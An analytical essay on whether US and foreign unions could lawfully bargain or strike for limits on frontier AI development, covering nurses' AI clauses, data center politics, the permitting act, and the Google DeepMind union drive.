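Nurses at a private hospital might propose a clause requiring management to bargain with them before adopting any AI tool. The hospital could lawfully agree, and a few hospitals have agreed to similar clauses. Whether the nurses could lawfully strike for the clause depends on what the tools do.

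It is well settled that a union can bargain over a tool that monitors nurses or helps decide whom to discipline. The union can probably also bargain over an acuity score that determines how many patients each nurse must care for, because the score works much like a production quota, one of the examples in *First National Maintenance* of a subject that is almost entirely about employment. It is also settled that if a tool changes hours, workloads or the number of jobs, the hospital must at least discuss those effects.

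A decision to replace nurses with software is the hard case, because the Supreme Court left the question of automation open in 1981 and has not returned to it. The union would cite *Fibreboard* and argue that the hospital was having the same work done more cheaply. The hospital would cite Stewart's remark about labor-saving machinery and say it bought the software for speed or accuracy. The twelve utilization review nurses at Montefiore would have a better argument than most, since the software took over a task that still had to be done and the hospital left the rest of its operation unchanged.

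Even when the hospital must bargain, it can usually go ahead once the two sides are deadlocked, unless a contract clause prevents it.

### A hospital must not buy from an unreviewed developer

Now suppose the nurses want to use the hospital's purchasing to influence frontier development. They propose a clause barring the hospital from buying from any company that trains frontier models without outside review. Hospital systems are large customers, and if enough of them signed such clauses, developers might notice.

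This looks like a hot cargo agreement, since the hospital would be promising a union to stop doing business with another company because of how that company behaves. The work-preservation exception doesn't seem to help, because the clause would allow the hospital to replace every nurse on a ward with a properly reviewed model, and because the hospital has no control over training runs. The clause would very probably be void, and a strike to get it would be unlawful. No court appears to have ruled on a clause like it, so this is an inference, but it follows closely from settled law.

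A differently worded clause might survive, such as one requiring the hospital to use only tools that independent experts have tested on patients like its own. This demand concerns a product that nurses must work with and may have to answer for, and it applies regardless of who made the tool or how they trained the model behind it. It would limit workplace use, and a developer could satisfy it without changing its next training run. Tying a clause more closely to the nurses' own work makes it legally safer but reduces its effect on frontier development.

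The union can also pursue the purchasing rule outside the contract. A hospital is free to adopt the rule on its own, and the union may try to persuade managers to do so, as long as it doesn't threaten or coerce them. The union may also hand out leaflets asking patients to support the rule.

Government employers are outside the National Labor Relations Act, so the hot cargo ban may not apply to a contract between a teachers' local and a school district. This could matter to the AFT, many of whose members work for public schools and colleges. State law would then determine whether the contract is lawful, and it often gives unions weaker rights to strike and to bargain over technology than the federal act does. A district may also have to buy from the lowest qualified bidder.

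### AI researchers demand a pause

For the last proposal, suppose the research staff of a frontier AI company had a union, whether or not that is likely, and demanded that the company stop training more capable models for a year.

The boycott rules would not be an obstacle, since the dispute would be with the researchers' own employer. But the demand concerns what the company makes, and product design was one of the Court's examples of a decision with only an indirect effect on employment. In *Otis*, the NLRB treated even the removal of a research department as a matter of business direction. The company would also argue that it needs speed and secrecy, two of the reasons the Court gave in 1981 for leaving such decisions to management. A pause is therefore probably a permissive subject of bargaining. The union could raise it, but the company could decline to discuss it, and a strike to force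 it into the contract would probably be unlawful.

The researchers' best counterargument is that the next model might do their jobs. Someone training their own replacement has a more direct interest in the product than an assembly-line worker has in an elevator. A sympathetic NLRB might put the decision in the middle group and weigh the benefit of bargaining against the burden on the company. But the burden of stopping its main line of research for a year would be enormous, so the union would probably lose under that test too.

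The union would do better with narrower demands. Suppose the company plans to have copies of its current model design and run the experiments that junior researchers run now. A demand that people keep this work resembles the carpenters' demand in *National Woodwork*. A strike for it would have a much better chance of being lawful, though the same doubt about automation applies as with the Montefiore nurses. The clause would limit how an AI company uses AI in its own workplace, but it would also slow development and keep people involved in building the successor model, which is close to what Weingarten wants from a ban on recursive self-improvement. It is the closest to a development limit of any clause that a union could plausibly insist on.

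A union could probably also insist that an employer not punish researchers for declining to work on a project or for reporting a danger, because discipline and work assignments are ordinary subjects of bargaining. Such a clause would not stop a training run unless many people used it.

| Demand | May a union strike for it? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bargains over AI's effects on nurses' jobs | Yes, if no contract forbids the strike | Settled |
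| Hospital bargains over replacing nurses with AI | Perhaps, if the aim is cheaper labor | Open question |
| Hospital refuses to buy from unreviewed developers | No | Strong inference from a settled ban |
| AI company pauses training | Probably not | Inference from cases on products and research |
| AI company keeps researchers' work for people | Probably | Inference from work-preservation cases |
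| AI company doesn't punish refusals to work on a project | Probably | Inference from ordinary bargaining practice |

An AI company could still agree to a pause voluntarily. Permissive subjects are lawful, so the clause would be enforceable, and a company that wanted to make a safety promise hard to break might find a union contract useful. But the pause would depend on the company wanting it, and the union would have done little to bring it about.

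### Sweden and Germany

Swedish unions have far more freedom to help one another than American unions do. In October 2023, mechanics at Tesla's Swedish workshops went on strike because the company refused to sign a collective agreement. In support, dockworkers stopped unloading Teslas, electricians stopped servicing charging stations, and postal workers held back license plates for new cars. Swedish law allows such action if the original dispute is lawful, even by unions whose own contracts otherwise forbid them to strike. In the United States, most of it would be an unlawful secondary boycott.

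So Swedish electricians could refuse to maintain an AI company's data center in support of the company's own striking staff. Swedish law also provides for agreements that give employees a say in how a business is run, which suggests that strikers could make broader demands than in the United States. But a union with members at the company must first have a lawful dispute with it. Sympathy action may also fail. Two years after the mechanics walked out, Tesla had still not signed a collective agreement and was still selling cars in Sweden.

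In Germany, employees elect works councils, which are legally separate from unions. Works councils may not call strikes, but they have a right of consent over certain decisions. For example, an employer can't introduce technology capable of monitoring employees' conduct or performance until the works council agrees or a conciliation board settles the matter. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

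This right is stronger than what most American unions have, but it covers only technology used at work, and it can be narrow even there. In January 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed and so was not monitoring them. The council would have had no stronger grounds to stop OpenAI from training its next model.

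German company law offers a more promising route. A company with more than 2,000 employees in Germany must generally give half the seats on its supervisory board to employee representatives. The board appoints the top managers and can require its approval for major decisions, which could include an expensive training run. Shareholders choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie, so employees couldn't impose a pause without the support of at least one shareholder representative. They would still take part in the decision, whereas American labor law doesn't guarantee employees a board seat. This route is limited because the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese companies.

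### Would reform reach development?

Stewart wrote in 1964 that Congress might one day give labor "a far heavier hand" in business decisions. Two recent proposals would strengthen unions' position, though neither is aimed at frontier AI development.

The first is the PRO Act, which the Economic Policy Institute supports in its brief on AI. The brief cites limits on surveillance and protection against displacement as examples of what bargaining has already achieved. The version of the bill that the House passed in 2021 would have repealed the bans on secondary boycotts and hot cargo agreements, and stopped employers from permanently replacing strikers.

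These changes would greatly affect the second proposal above. The nurses' clause on unreviewed developers would no longer be void, and dockworkers could refuse to unload an AI company's chips without breaking boycott law, although their no-strike clauses would still bind them. The bill would do less for the researchers. It did not change the definition of mandatory subjects, so an AI company could still refuse to discuss a pause. For the same reason, the nurses might be free to sign the purchasing clause but not to insist on it. The PRO Act would therefore give unions more ways to pressure AI developers from outside the companies than from within them.

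The PRO Act is unlikely to become law soon. Supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate unless its rules change, and President Trump could veto the bill. In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urges unions to make it a priority for the incoming Democratic Congress. *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO's legislative director spent more than two hours defending the bill against hostile Republicans at a hearing on 3 December.

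The other proposal is sectoral bargaining, which the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* defines as one or more unions negotiating with several employers to reach an agreement that covers every workplace in an industry or region. Hollywood has something close to this because its main employers choose to negotiate together, but most American unions bargain with one employer at a time. A model state bill from the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026), at Harvard Law School, describes that system as poorly suited to industry-wide problems such as automation and AI. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* makes a similar argument.

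States can't set up sectoral bargaining for most private employers now, because federal labor law preempts it. In 2026 the NLRB asked a court to permanently block a California law that would let the state's labor board perform some of the NLRB's duties when the NLRB can't, according to Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*. Patrick Oakford's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (Roosevelt Institute, November 2026) proposes that Congress lift preemption for bargaining between unions and groups of employers over AI and related technologies. It also backs industry standard boards, which bring together workers, employers and government to set minimum standards for an industry. States can already create boards of this kind, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025).

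Suppose California created a hospital board that barred hospitals from using diagnostic tools that hadn't been independently tested. The rule would work like a deployment limit because every hospital in the state would have to comply, whether or not it had a union. A developer that wanted to sell to California hospitals would have to pay for the tests. It could still train any model it liked, and it might decide not to sell to those hospitals at all.

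A labor board for the AI industry itself would come closer to limiting development. It could set rules on staffing, working hours and protection for employees who report dangers, and some of those rules might slow a training run. It could order a pause only if the state gave it that power, and boards have typically dealt with pay and basic conditions. A legislature willing to let a labor board halt training would presumably also be willing to pass a frontier safety law, which would be simpler and wouldn't need to treat a catastrophic risk as a working condition.

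## Why unions divide over data centers

Weingarten called for a pause on dangerous frontier systems on 1 December 2026. The same day, the House of Representatives gave final approval to a law that will make it easier to build data centers and the power plants that supply them. The AFL-CIO supported the law, as did most of the building trades unions, which represent electricians, plumbers, carpenters and other construction workers. AI has brought the building trades a great deal of work.

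### How construction workers get hired

Most construction workers have no permanent employer. A union electrician typically belongs to a local that runs a hiring hall. When a contractor wins a job, it asks the hall for electricians, and the local sends people from the top of its out-of-work list. The contractor lays them off when the wiring is finished, and they put their names back on the list. Contractors usually pay into the union's health and pension funds for each hour worked, so a member who waits too long for the next job can lose health insurance as well as wages.

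Apprentices depend on the same flow of work. They learn mostly on the job, over four or five years, and a local can't take on many apprentices unless contractors have jobs for them.

A data center is close to an ideal project for such a local. It holds far more electrical and cooling equipment than a warehouse of the same size, and a large campus can take years to finish. Suppose an electrician earns $55 an hour and finds 1,300 hours of work in a slow year, which comes to $71,500. If data centers provide a steady 2,000 hours, the same electrician earns $110,000 at the same wage.

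Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) covers Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data center work has greatly expanded members' hours and let the local bring in hundreds of apprentices. This account comes from the local's political coordinator, who has reason to stress the benefits, but national spending figures make it credible. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and totaled more than $133 billion over two years. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier, so a local that lost data center work would have trouble replacing it.

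### Comparing 319,000 jobs with 208,000 layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists have counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They also estimate that construction employment tied to data centers has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, the two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs.

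The layoff figure is a running total of announced layoffs. It includes people who found new jobs the following month, and probably some whom their employers would have dismissed anyway. It leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill. The construction figure is an estimate, rather than a headcount, of how far employment exceeds what Goldman would otherwise expect, and those jobs end when the buildings are done.

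A somewhat fairer comparison uses another Goldman estimate, that as of June AI was reducing net employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. At that pace, losses would take 29 months to match the construction gain. The pace may well change, though. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. Goldman also expects AI to eventually displace as many as one in 11 workers, and thinks companies will probably wait for a recession to make many of the cuts, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026).

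The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. A laid-off graphic designer can't quickly retrain to wire data centers, and the electricians who do that work belong to a different union, if the designer had one at all. The building trades are already seeing gains, while most of the losses that other unions fear are still forecasts.

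### The building trades' deals with AI companies

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions, has formalized this common interest. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for building the Michigan campus of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI runs with Oracle and other companies.

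An agreement for a whole construction site usually sets pay and working conditions for every craft before work begins, requires hiring through union halls, and forbids strikes until the project is complete. If the Michigan agreement follows that pattern, the companies get a reliable supply of skilled labor and the unions get years of work, without either side having to discuss what OpenAI will train there.

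Unions that build data centers also help the companies politically. According to Mills Rodrigo, they have been among the most active opponents of state and national moratoriums on new construction. AI companies need such allies because their projects are unpopular. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development in the November 2026 elections. An electrician who lives nearby is probably a better advocate for a project at a county hearing than a company's lawyer.

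### Electricians and office workers

The disagreement became public in late summer 2026. In August, Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep streaming movies, banking online and using chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in The Guardian in September that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible.

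Slaiman is right that online services need data centers, but people could already stream movies and bank online before the AI boom, so his examples don't justify building at the current pace. Turner's argument is stronger on pace, and his members have a stake in it because a model that can handle correspondence and accounts could do much of an office worker's job. An electrician might get two years of work building a data center whose computers then replace clerical workers for the next twenty years.

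Turner's proposal would only partly protect those clerks, because companies already have enough computing power to sell today's models to many offices and could build some new data centers abroad. The electricians' loss would be immediate and certain, while the clerks' gain would depend on how much the shortage of computing power slowed AI down.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium on building data centers. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and other union leaders made clear they did not support it, Axios reported. Lynch argued that unions could help build data centers responsibly and that hospitals and universities would need them. The convention easily passed its AI resolution, which did not endorse a moratorium.

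The AFT doesn't support a national moratorium either. Weingarten, its president, said so over the summer, although she had appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled the legislation. By December she was asking for a pause on frontier AI, but not on building the data centers it needs. She may think the moratorium is too broad, since it would stop data centers that run hospital records as well as those that train frontier models. She may also want to avoid a fight with the building trades.

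### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Unions had to take sides more openly over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

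The Act shortens federal environmental reviews, gives opponents less time to challenge a project in court, and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit. Although it also applies to wind farms, power lines, gas pipelines and much else, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes it as very much a data center bill, because a lack of electricity is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. In return, data centers must pay for more of the power and grid upgrades they need. That could cost them about $55 billion over a decade, roughly $35 billion more than under earlier policy, according to a sponsor's figures in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

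So the Act has the opposite effect of a development limit. It removes one of the main things that could have delayed larger training runs, though it doesn't mandate them.

| Organization | Position on the Act | In the AFL-CIO? |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | For | – |
| IBEW, Laborers, Ironworkers, Boilermakers, plumbers and other building trades | For | Yes |
| Teamsters | For | No |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Against | Yes |
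| National Nurses United | Against | Yes |
| National Education Association | Against | No |
| International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) | Against | No |

*Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform* (McIntosh, 2026) is the source for most of these positions. The nurses' position comes from *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), published on a climate advocacy site that opposes the Act. Johnson also reports that several public employees' unions opposed it. Neither article lists the AFT on either side.

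These unions would very likely have supported the Act even without AI, so the table should not be read as a vote on AI. Boilermakers Union's *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) gave members a script for calling Congress and promised more gas and nuclear plants, refineries and carbon capture projects, but did not mention data centers. In May 2023, Liz Shuler told senators that permitting reform for clean energy was a top priority for members in mining, manufacturing and construction (*Written Testimony of Elizabeth H. Shuler*, 2023).

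The bill's opponents weren't asking for frontier safety either. ILWU (2026) objected to shorter reviews, weaker court challenges and data centers on public land, which it feared would harm rivers and local water supplies. Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union came closer to the subject when she cited voters' distrust of AI companies and noted that the "AI lobby" was among the bill's biggest supporters. But she wanted Congress to write a better permitting law, and didn't say how capable AI should become.

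The Teamsters sued California to keep driverless trucks off the road, and four months later they backed a law that will speed up construction for the companies that train AI models. Their support for that law is the clearest sign that unions based their positions on their members' work rather than on a general view of AI.

### How the federation handles a split

When affiliates disagree, the AFL-CIO's officers can't order either side to give way. They can back one side, look for wording both can accept, or leave the matter alone.

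The AFL-CIO has sided with the building trades in earlier disputes. Heatmap's *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026) traces the modern conflict to the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which the building trades wanted and Presidents Obama and Biden opposed. In 2016 the AFL-CIO endorsed the Dakota Access oil pipeline, even though National Nurses United and the Communications Workers of America opposed it. In 2019 it wrote to the Green New Deal's sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez, that the plan made promises that were "not achievable or realistic."

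One reason unions divide over data centers is that the building trades care more about them than other unions do. If the AFL-CIO's executive council considered endorsing a data center moratorium, the proposal would threaten the next jobs of thousands of an electricians' union's members, and the union's president would probably fight it harder than anything else on the agenda. A teachers' union might mildly favor the proposal, but its members would lose no pay if the council voted it down. The electricians could also threaten to withhold money or leave, and the officers would be risking this for a statement that no affiliate has to follow.

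A council that can't risk endorsing the moratorium may not want to condemn it either, because office workers and nurses would object. Its remaining options are to stay silent or pass a general resolution about workers' control of technology, such as Resolution 7. Silence usually helps whoever is already going ahead, even though it can look neutral. If the federation takes no position on a campus in Michigan, for example, the contractors keep building it.

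Unions unite more easily when a demand doesn't take work away from any affiliate, as when the AFL-CIO and its allies opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025. The federation also took a position on the permitting act, perhaps because the affiliates that cared most about it nearly all agreed. Even some building trades took time to endorse the bill. The IBEW, which often sides with electric utilities, had not done so by early October but was listed as a supporter when it passed.

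### Would the building trades oppose limits on AI development?

Electricians may not oppose every limit on frontier AI development, even though it is closely connected to the data centers they help build. The effect on construction work would vary greatly depending on how legislators designed the limits.

A moratorium on data center construction is the worst outcome for the building trades because it directly stops their work. It is also an unreliable way to slow frontier AI, since a company could train a larger model in its existing data centers or build new ones in another country. A long moratorium, however, would eventually leave American developers short of computing power.

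A cap on training compute would not apply to the finished models that data centers run for customers. Suppose a company plans ten data centers, three mainly for training and seven mainly for serving customers. A moratorium would stop all ten. Under a cap, the company might cancel the three training centers, or build them anyway and use the chips to serve more customers. The proportions would vary by company, and the same building can often do both kinds of work.

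A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict how a company does its research without limiting how many data centers it owns. The ban might slightly reduce demand for computing power, because research agents use a lot of it, but no electrician would lose work immediately.

| Limit | Direct effect on construction work | Possible later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new data centers | Stops new projects | Work moves abroad or resumes when it ends |
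| Cap on training compute | Some projects for training canceled | Lower demand if models improve more slowly |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Little or none | Lower demand if models improve more slowly |

The building trades could find a reason to object to all three in the last column. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and investors presumably expect future models to earn much more than current ones. If a pause shook their confidence, they might stop funding even data centers that would only have run existing models. Union members also have savings in a stock market that high AI valuations support, as Mills Rodrigo notes. And an AI company that disliked a compute cap could tell its construction unions, truthfully or not, that the cap would kill their next project.

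Still, this objection is weaker than the one to a moratorium, because the loss would be delayed and uncertain, and cheaper electricity or more customers could outweigh it. It seems quite likely that the building trades would fight a moratorium hard, oppose a strict compute cap less strongly, and pay little attention to a ban on recursive self-improvement unless AI companies asked them to get involved.

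This prediction hasn't been well tested yet. The building trades don't appear to have taken a position on Weingarten's call or on the SAFE AI Act. If they lobbied against the bill's limits on the growth of AI capabilities, that would be good evidence that the conflict over data centers extends to development limits. If they stayed out of the debate over the bill while continuing to fight data center moratoriums, people who want a pause would have a strong reason to keep development limits separate from those moratoriums.

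Opposition to data centers is already a popular movement that wins local votes, mostly over electricity bills, water and noise. A cap on training compute has no comparable following. A campaign for a cap that avoided data centers to keep electricians' unions neutral might lose many of the people who are angriest at AI companies.

### What the building trades could ask for

Some labor leaders want unions to bargain for conditions on the data center boom instead of trying to stop it. Lynch's argument for building responsibly is consistent with this approach. Nelson was more specific in her letter to the House, calling for federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and open negotiations that give workers and local residents a share of the benefits.

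Such conditions suit the building trades well. A company that expects to spend billions of dollars on a campus can afford union wages, apprenticeships and a new substation, and may gladly pay for them if they bring local support. But none of these would affect the models the company later trains there, and they would probably make training easier by reducing opposition to construction.

A union could try to make its support for a new campus conditional on frontier safety, for instance by asking the developer to promise that independent experts will test any model trained there before the company uses it. The boycott rules would probably allow this, since the developer would be promising something about its own conduct, not agreeing to shun another company. The rules are much less likely to allow a contractor to promise to turn down work from unsafe developers, because the exception for construction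 sites covers who does the work at the site, not what the owner later does with the building.

A local would find it hard to insist on a safety test if the developer refused. Its members would benefit from the test no more than anyone else in the country, but they alone would lose wages if the company took the project elsewhere. Most officers would drop the safety condition long before the apprenticeships, and their members would expect them to.

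The new permitting act may also have made union support less valuable. Before it passed, developers and energy companies needed votes from Democrats, whom the building trades could help persuade. Blum reports that any version was less likely to pass the next year, once Democrats controlled the House, so the unions had good reason to hurry. The law should bring their members a great deal of work. Whitehouse (2026), in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act*, predicted more than 100,000 mostly union jobs, though he was one of the bill's sponsors. But the Act's main requirement for data centers concerns who pays for power. It doesn't require outside review of the models trained in them, and the building trades don't seem to have asked for that.

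The building trades still have influence over state and local decisions, where developers face the most opposition. That influence could matter to the rest of the labor movement, though less than a union veto over training would. The AFT could help the building trades defend union-built data centers, and in return the building trades could agree to stay neutral on a ban on recursive self-improvement. Each side would give up something it cares about fairly little. AFT president Randi Weingarten has already declined to support a national moratorium, so she could offer this deal without changing her position, but there is no public sign that she or anyone else has done so.

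## Who has leverage over frontier AI companies

Workers can slow frontier AI development only if their refusal delays the next model before the company finds a way around it. Researchers at AI companies work directly on the models and are hard to replace, but very few have a union that can bargain for them. Data center electricians are much better organized, but a strike today would mostly delay models whose training hasn't started.

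### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced union drive at a frontier developer appears to be at Google DeepMind in London. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED, dates the drive's start to February 2025, the month Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development.

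In May 2026 DeepMind employees asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted, with 98 percent in favor, according to Fortune (2026), though some reports said DeepMind's staff as a whole had voted to unionize. Google refused recognition two weeks later and agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left employees feeling that management wasn't taking them seriously.

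On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. Organizers expect the vote in the coming months. It would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people, depending on the report, or about 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce. If most voters say yes, Google must recognize the unions.

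The organizers mainly want Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries, but they also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds (Steinhorn 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). These demands concern who uses Google's AI and who has to work on it, so Google could meet both and still train more capable models as fast as before. But in an email to UK staff, the organizers also asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed," which could cover much more.

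DeepMind says staff may bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. British law mostly supports the company, since recognition through the committee normally guarantees bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree voluntarily to anything broader, so the unions would need another way to press for it. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reported that in May organizers were discussing "research strikes," in which employees would temporarily stop work on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model.

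The employees Steinhorn interviewed think they have leverage because their skills are scarce. They said that DeepMind worries a lot about people leaving and hasn't laid anyone off in years. As union supporters, they have reason to be optimistic, but a recent resignation suggests they are partly right. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over the company's military contracts. She also published her employment agreement, which barred her for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now considering changing that clause for existing staff, according to Steinhorn. Liguori's well-publicized resignation may therefore win employees more freedom to speak, but it hasn't ended the contracts she objected to.

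The organizers hope that OpenAI and Anthropic staff in Britain will copy them. Recruiting in the country has become somewhat easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its offices.

### A minority union and several letters

Google's North American employees have had a union since January 2021. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, accepts both direct employees and contract staff. It is a minority union, which people join individually without winning an election for a whole bargaining unit. Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions* explained at the union's launch that such a union can't force Alphabet to bargain.

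Alphabet Workers Union's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts its membership at "over a thousand." Dues are 1 percent of total pay, so the union's examples of an engineer who pays $3,000 a year and a contractor who pays $400 or less imply incomes of about $300,000 and $40,000 or less. The contractor probably needs a raise and health insurance more urgently than a say in the next version of Gemini, so the union would have to work hard to unite its members behind a demand about AI development.

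The union's strongest legal results have come from small groups of contract staff. Writers employed by the consulting company Accenture to work on Google projects won a contract in December 2024. In April 2026 the NLRB found that Google also had a duty to bargain with them and had broken the law by refusing (The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google’s obligation to bargain*, 2026). Direct employees have relied on petitions. In July the union delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs (KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs*, 2026). That is several times the union's claimed membership, which suggests that many Google employees will sign a petition but not pay dues.

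The largest statement by AI company staff about the pace of development is "Pacing the Frontier," a July 2026 letter whose signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down. The number of signers rose from 1,134 at launch to 1,224. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter.

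A petition puts little pressure on a boss who signs it. The letter asked no company to slow down now, and a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the signers would stop work to get one. It is better evidence that they share Weingarten's worry about recursive self-improvement, which the letter also warned about. Unions that lobbied for limits on such research could cite more than a thousand people who know how it works.

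Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single lab can risk going first. A strike at one company would face the same problem, because its rivals would keep training models. A simultaneous walkout at all the leading American companies would avoid much of this problem, and some managers might privately welcome it, but it would take far more organization than a letter.

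Employees have put more direct pressure on their employers over other subjects. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. At Meta, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against a program that collects data on their computer use to train AI models (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). The petition is an ordinary complaint about surveillance, but it also concerns AI development because the employees' work is the training material. If enough of them could refuse, Meta would have to pay for similar data or do without it.

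### Pay, shares and other job offers

Well-paid researchers can afford to miss a few paychecks, which ought to make it easier for them to strike. But many also own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to avoid demands that would reduce the company's value.

Suppose a researcher with $3 million in company shares goes on strike for a pause in AI development. She loses $10,000 in pay each week. If the strike lowers the share price by 5 percent, she loses another $150,000 on paper. If the strike succeeds and the pause halves the company's value, she loses $1.5 million on paper. A strike for higher pay would put much less of her wealth at risk.

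These sums are becoming more real as AI companies prepare to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* observed that a listing could make many employees very wealthy. The effect might reverse later, because employees who have sold most of their shares can afford to quit or strike on principle.

Shares can also carry votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's board. Few union members have such formal power. But the employees would need the founders to agree with them, and Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

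Researchers who dislike their employer's decisions can usually find another job quickly. This makes a threat to leave believable, but they also need a union less. If a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, OpenAI gains the skills Google loses, so frontier AI as a whole hardly slows down. Her departure would slow it only if she left the field or if enough people left together.

At most AI companies, nobody has the job of organizing such a group. Staff have no elected committee, strike fund or membership list, so they have to start from scratch each time they want to act together. This may change. An anonymous DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are interested in organizing, partly over how the company is governed, and that American AI workers' concern about human extinction might be enough to start a union movement. This is one person's opinion about other people's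 workplaces, so it is weak evidence for now.

### When AI does more of the research

According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own software. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. The effect on researchers' bargaining power depends on how much direction the AI still needs.

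Suppose 100 researchers each direct AI agents that do the work of four people. If the agents stop when they run out of instructions, a walkout by the researchers stops the work of 500 people. If better agents can plan and run a week of experiments by themselves, the same walkout stops only the researchers' own work for the first week, and a few managers could then give the agents new instructions.

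AI can increase researchers' leverage for a while before it makes them easier to replace. The DeepMind organizers seem to understand this, since they told Steinhorn that staff should unionize now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. A contract that reserved certain decisions for people could preserve some of researchers' leverage, which is one reason a company might resist it.

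The cost of idle computers could also strengthen a strike. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the company paid that evenly over ten years, which is only an assumption, it would pay about $1.5 billion a week. A walkout that left a tenth of that capacity unused would waste about $150 million a week. But the company could use some of the spare chips to serve customers if there was enough demand.

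### Builders, power workers, chipmakers and data labelers

Google says unionized workers do most of the labor on its data centers, and technology companies say they need to train hundreds of thousands more people in the skilled trades (Fortune, 2026). A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania, which had recruited no apprentices for four years, now has a class of more than 200 and still needs more. Apprenticeships take years, so a company could not quickly replace unionized builders who went on strike. But these workers want the jobs, and many have promised not to strike while a project lasts.

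Power workers could in theory act much faster, because a training run stops without electricity. But a utility's staff can't easily refuse to serve one customer. If they struck, managers would probably keep the plants running for a while, and some large data centers have their own generators. A strike that did cause blackouts would also affect homes and hospitals, and most unions would lose the public's sympathy long before they stopped a training run.

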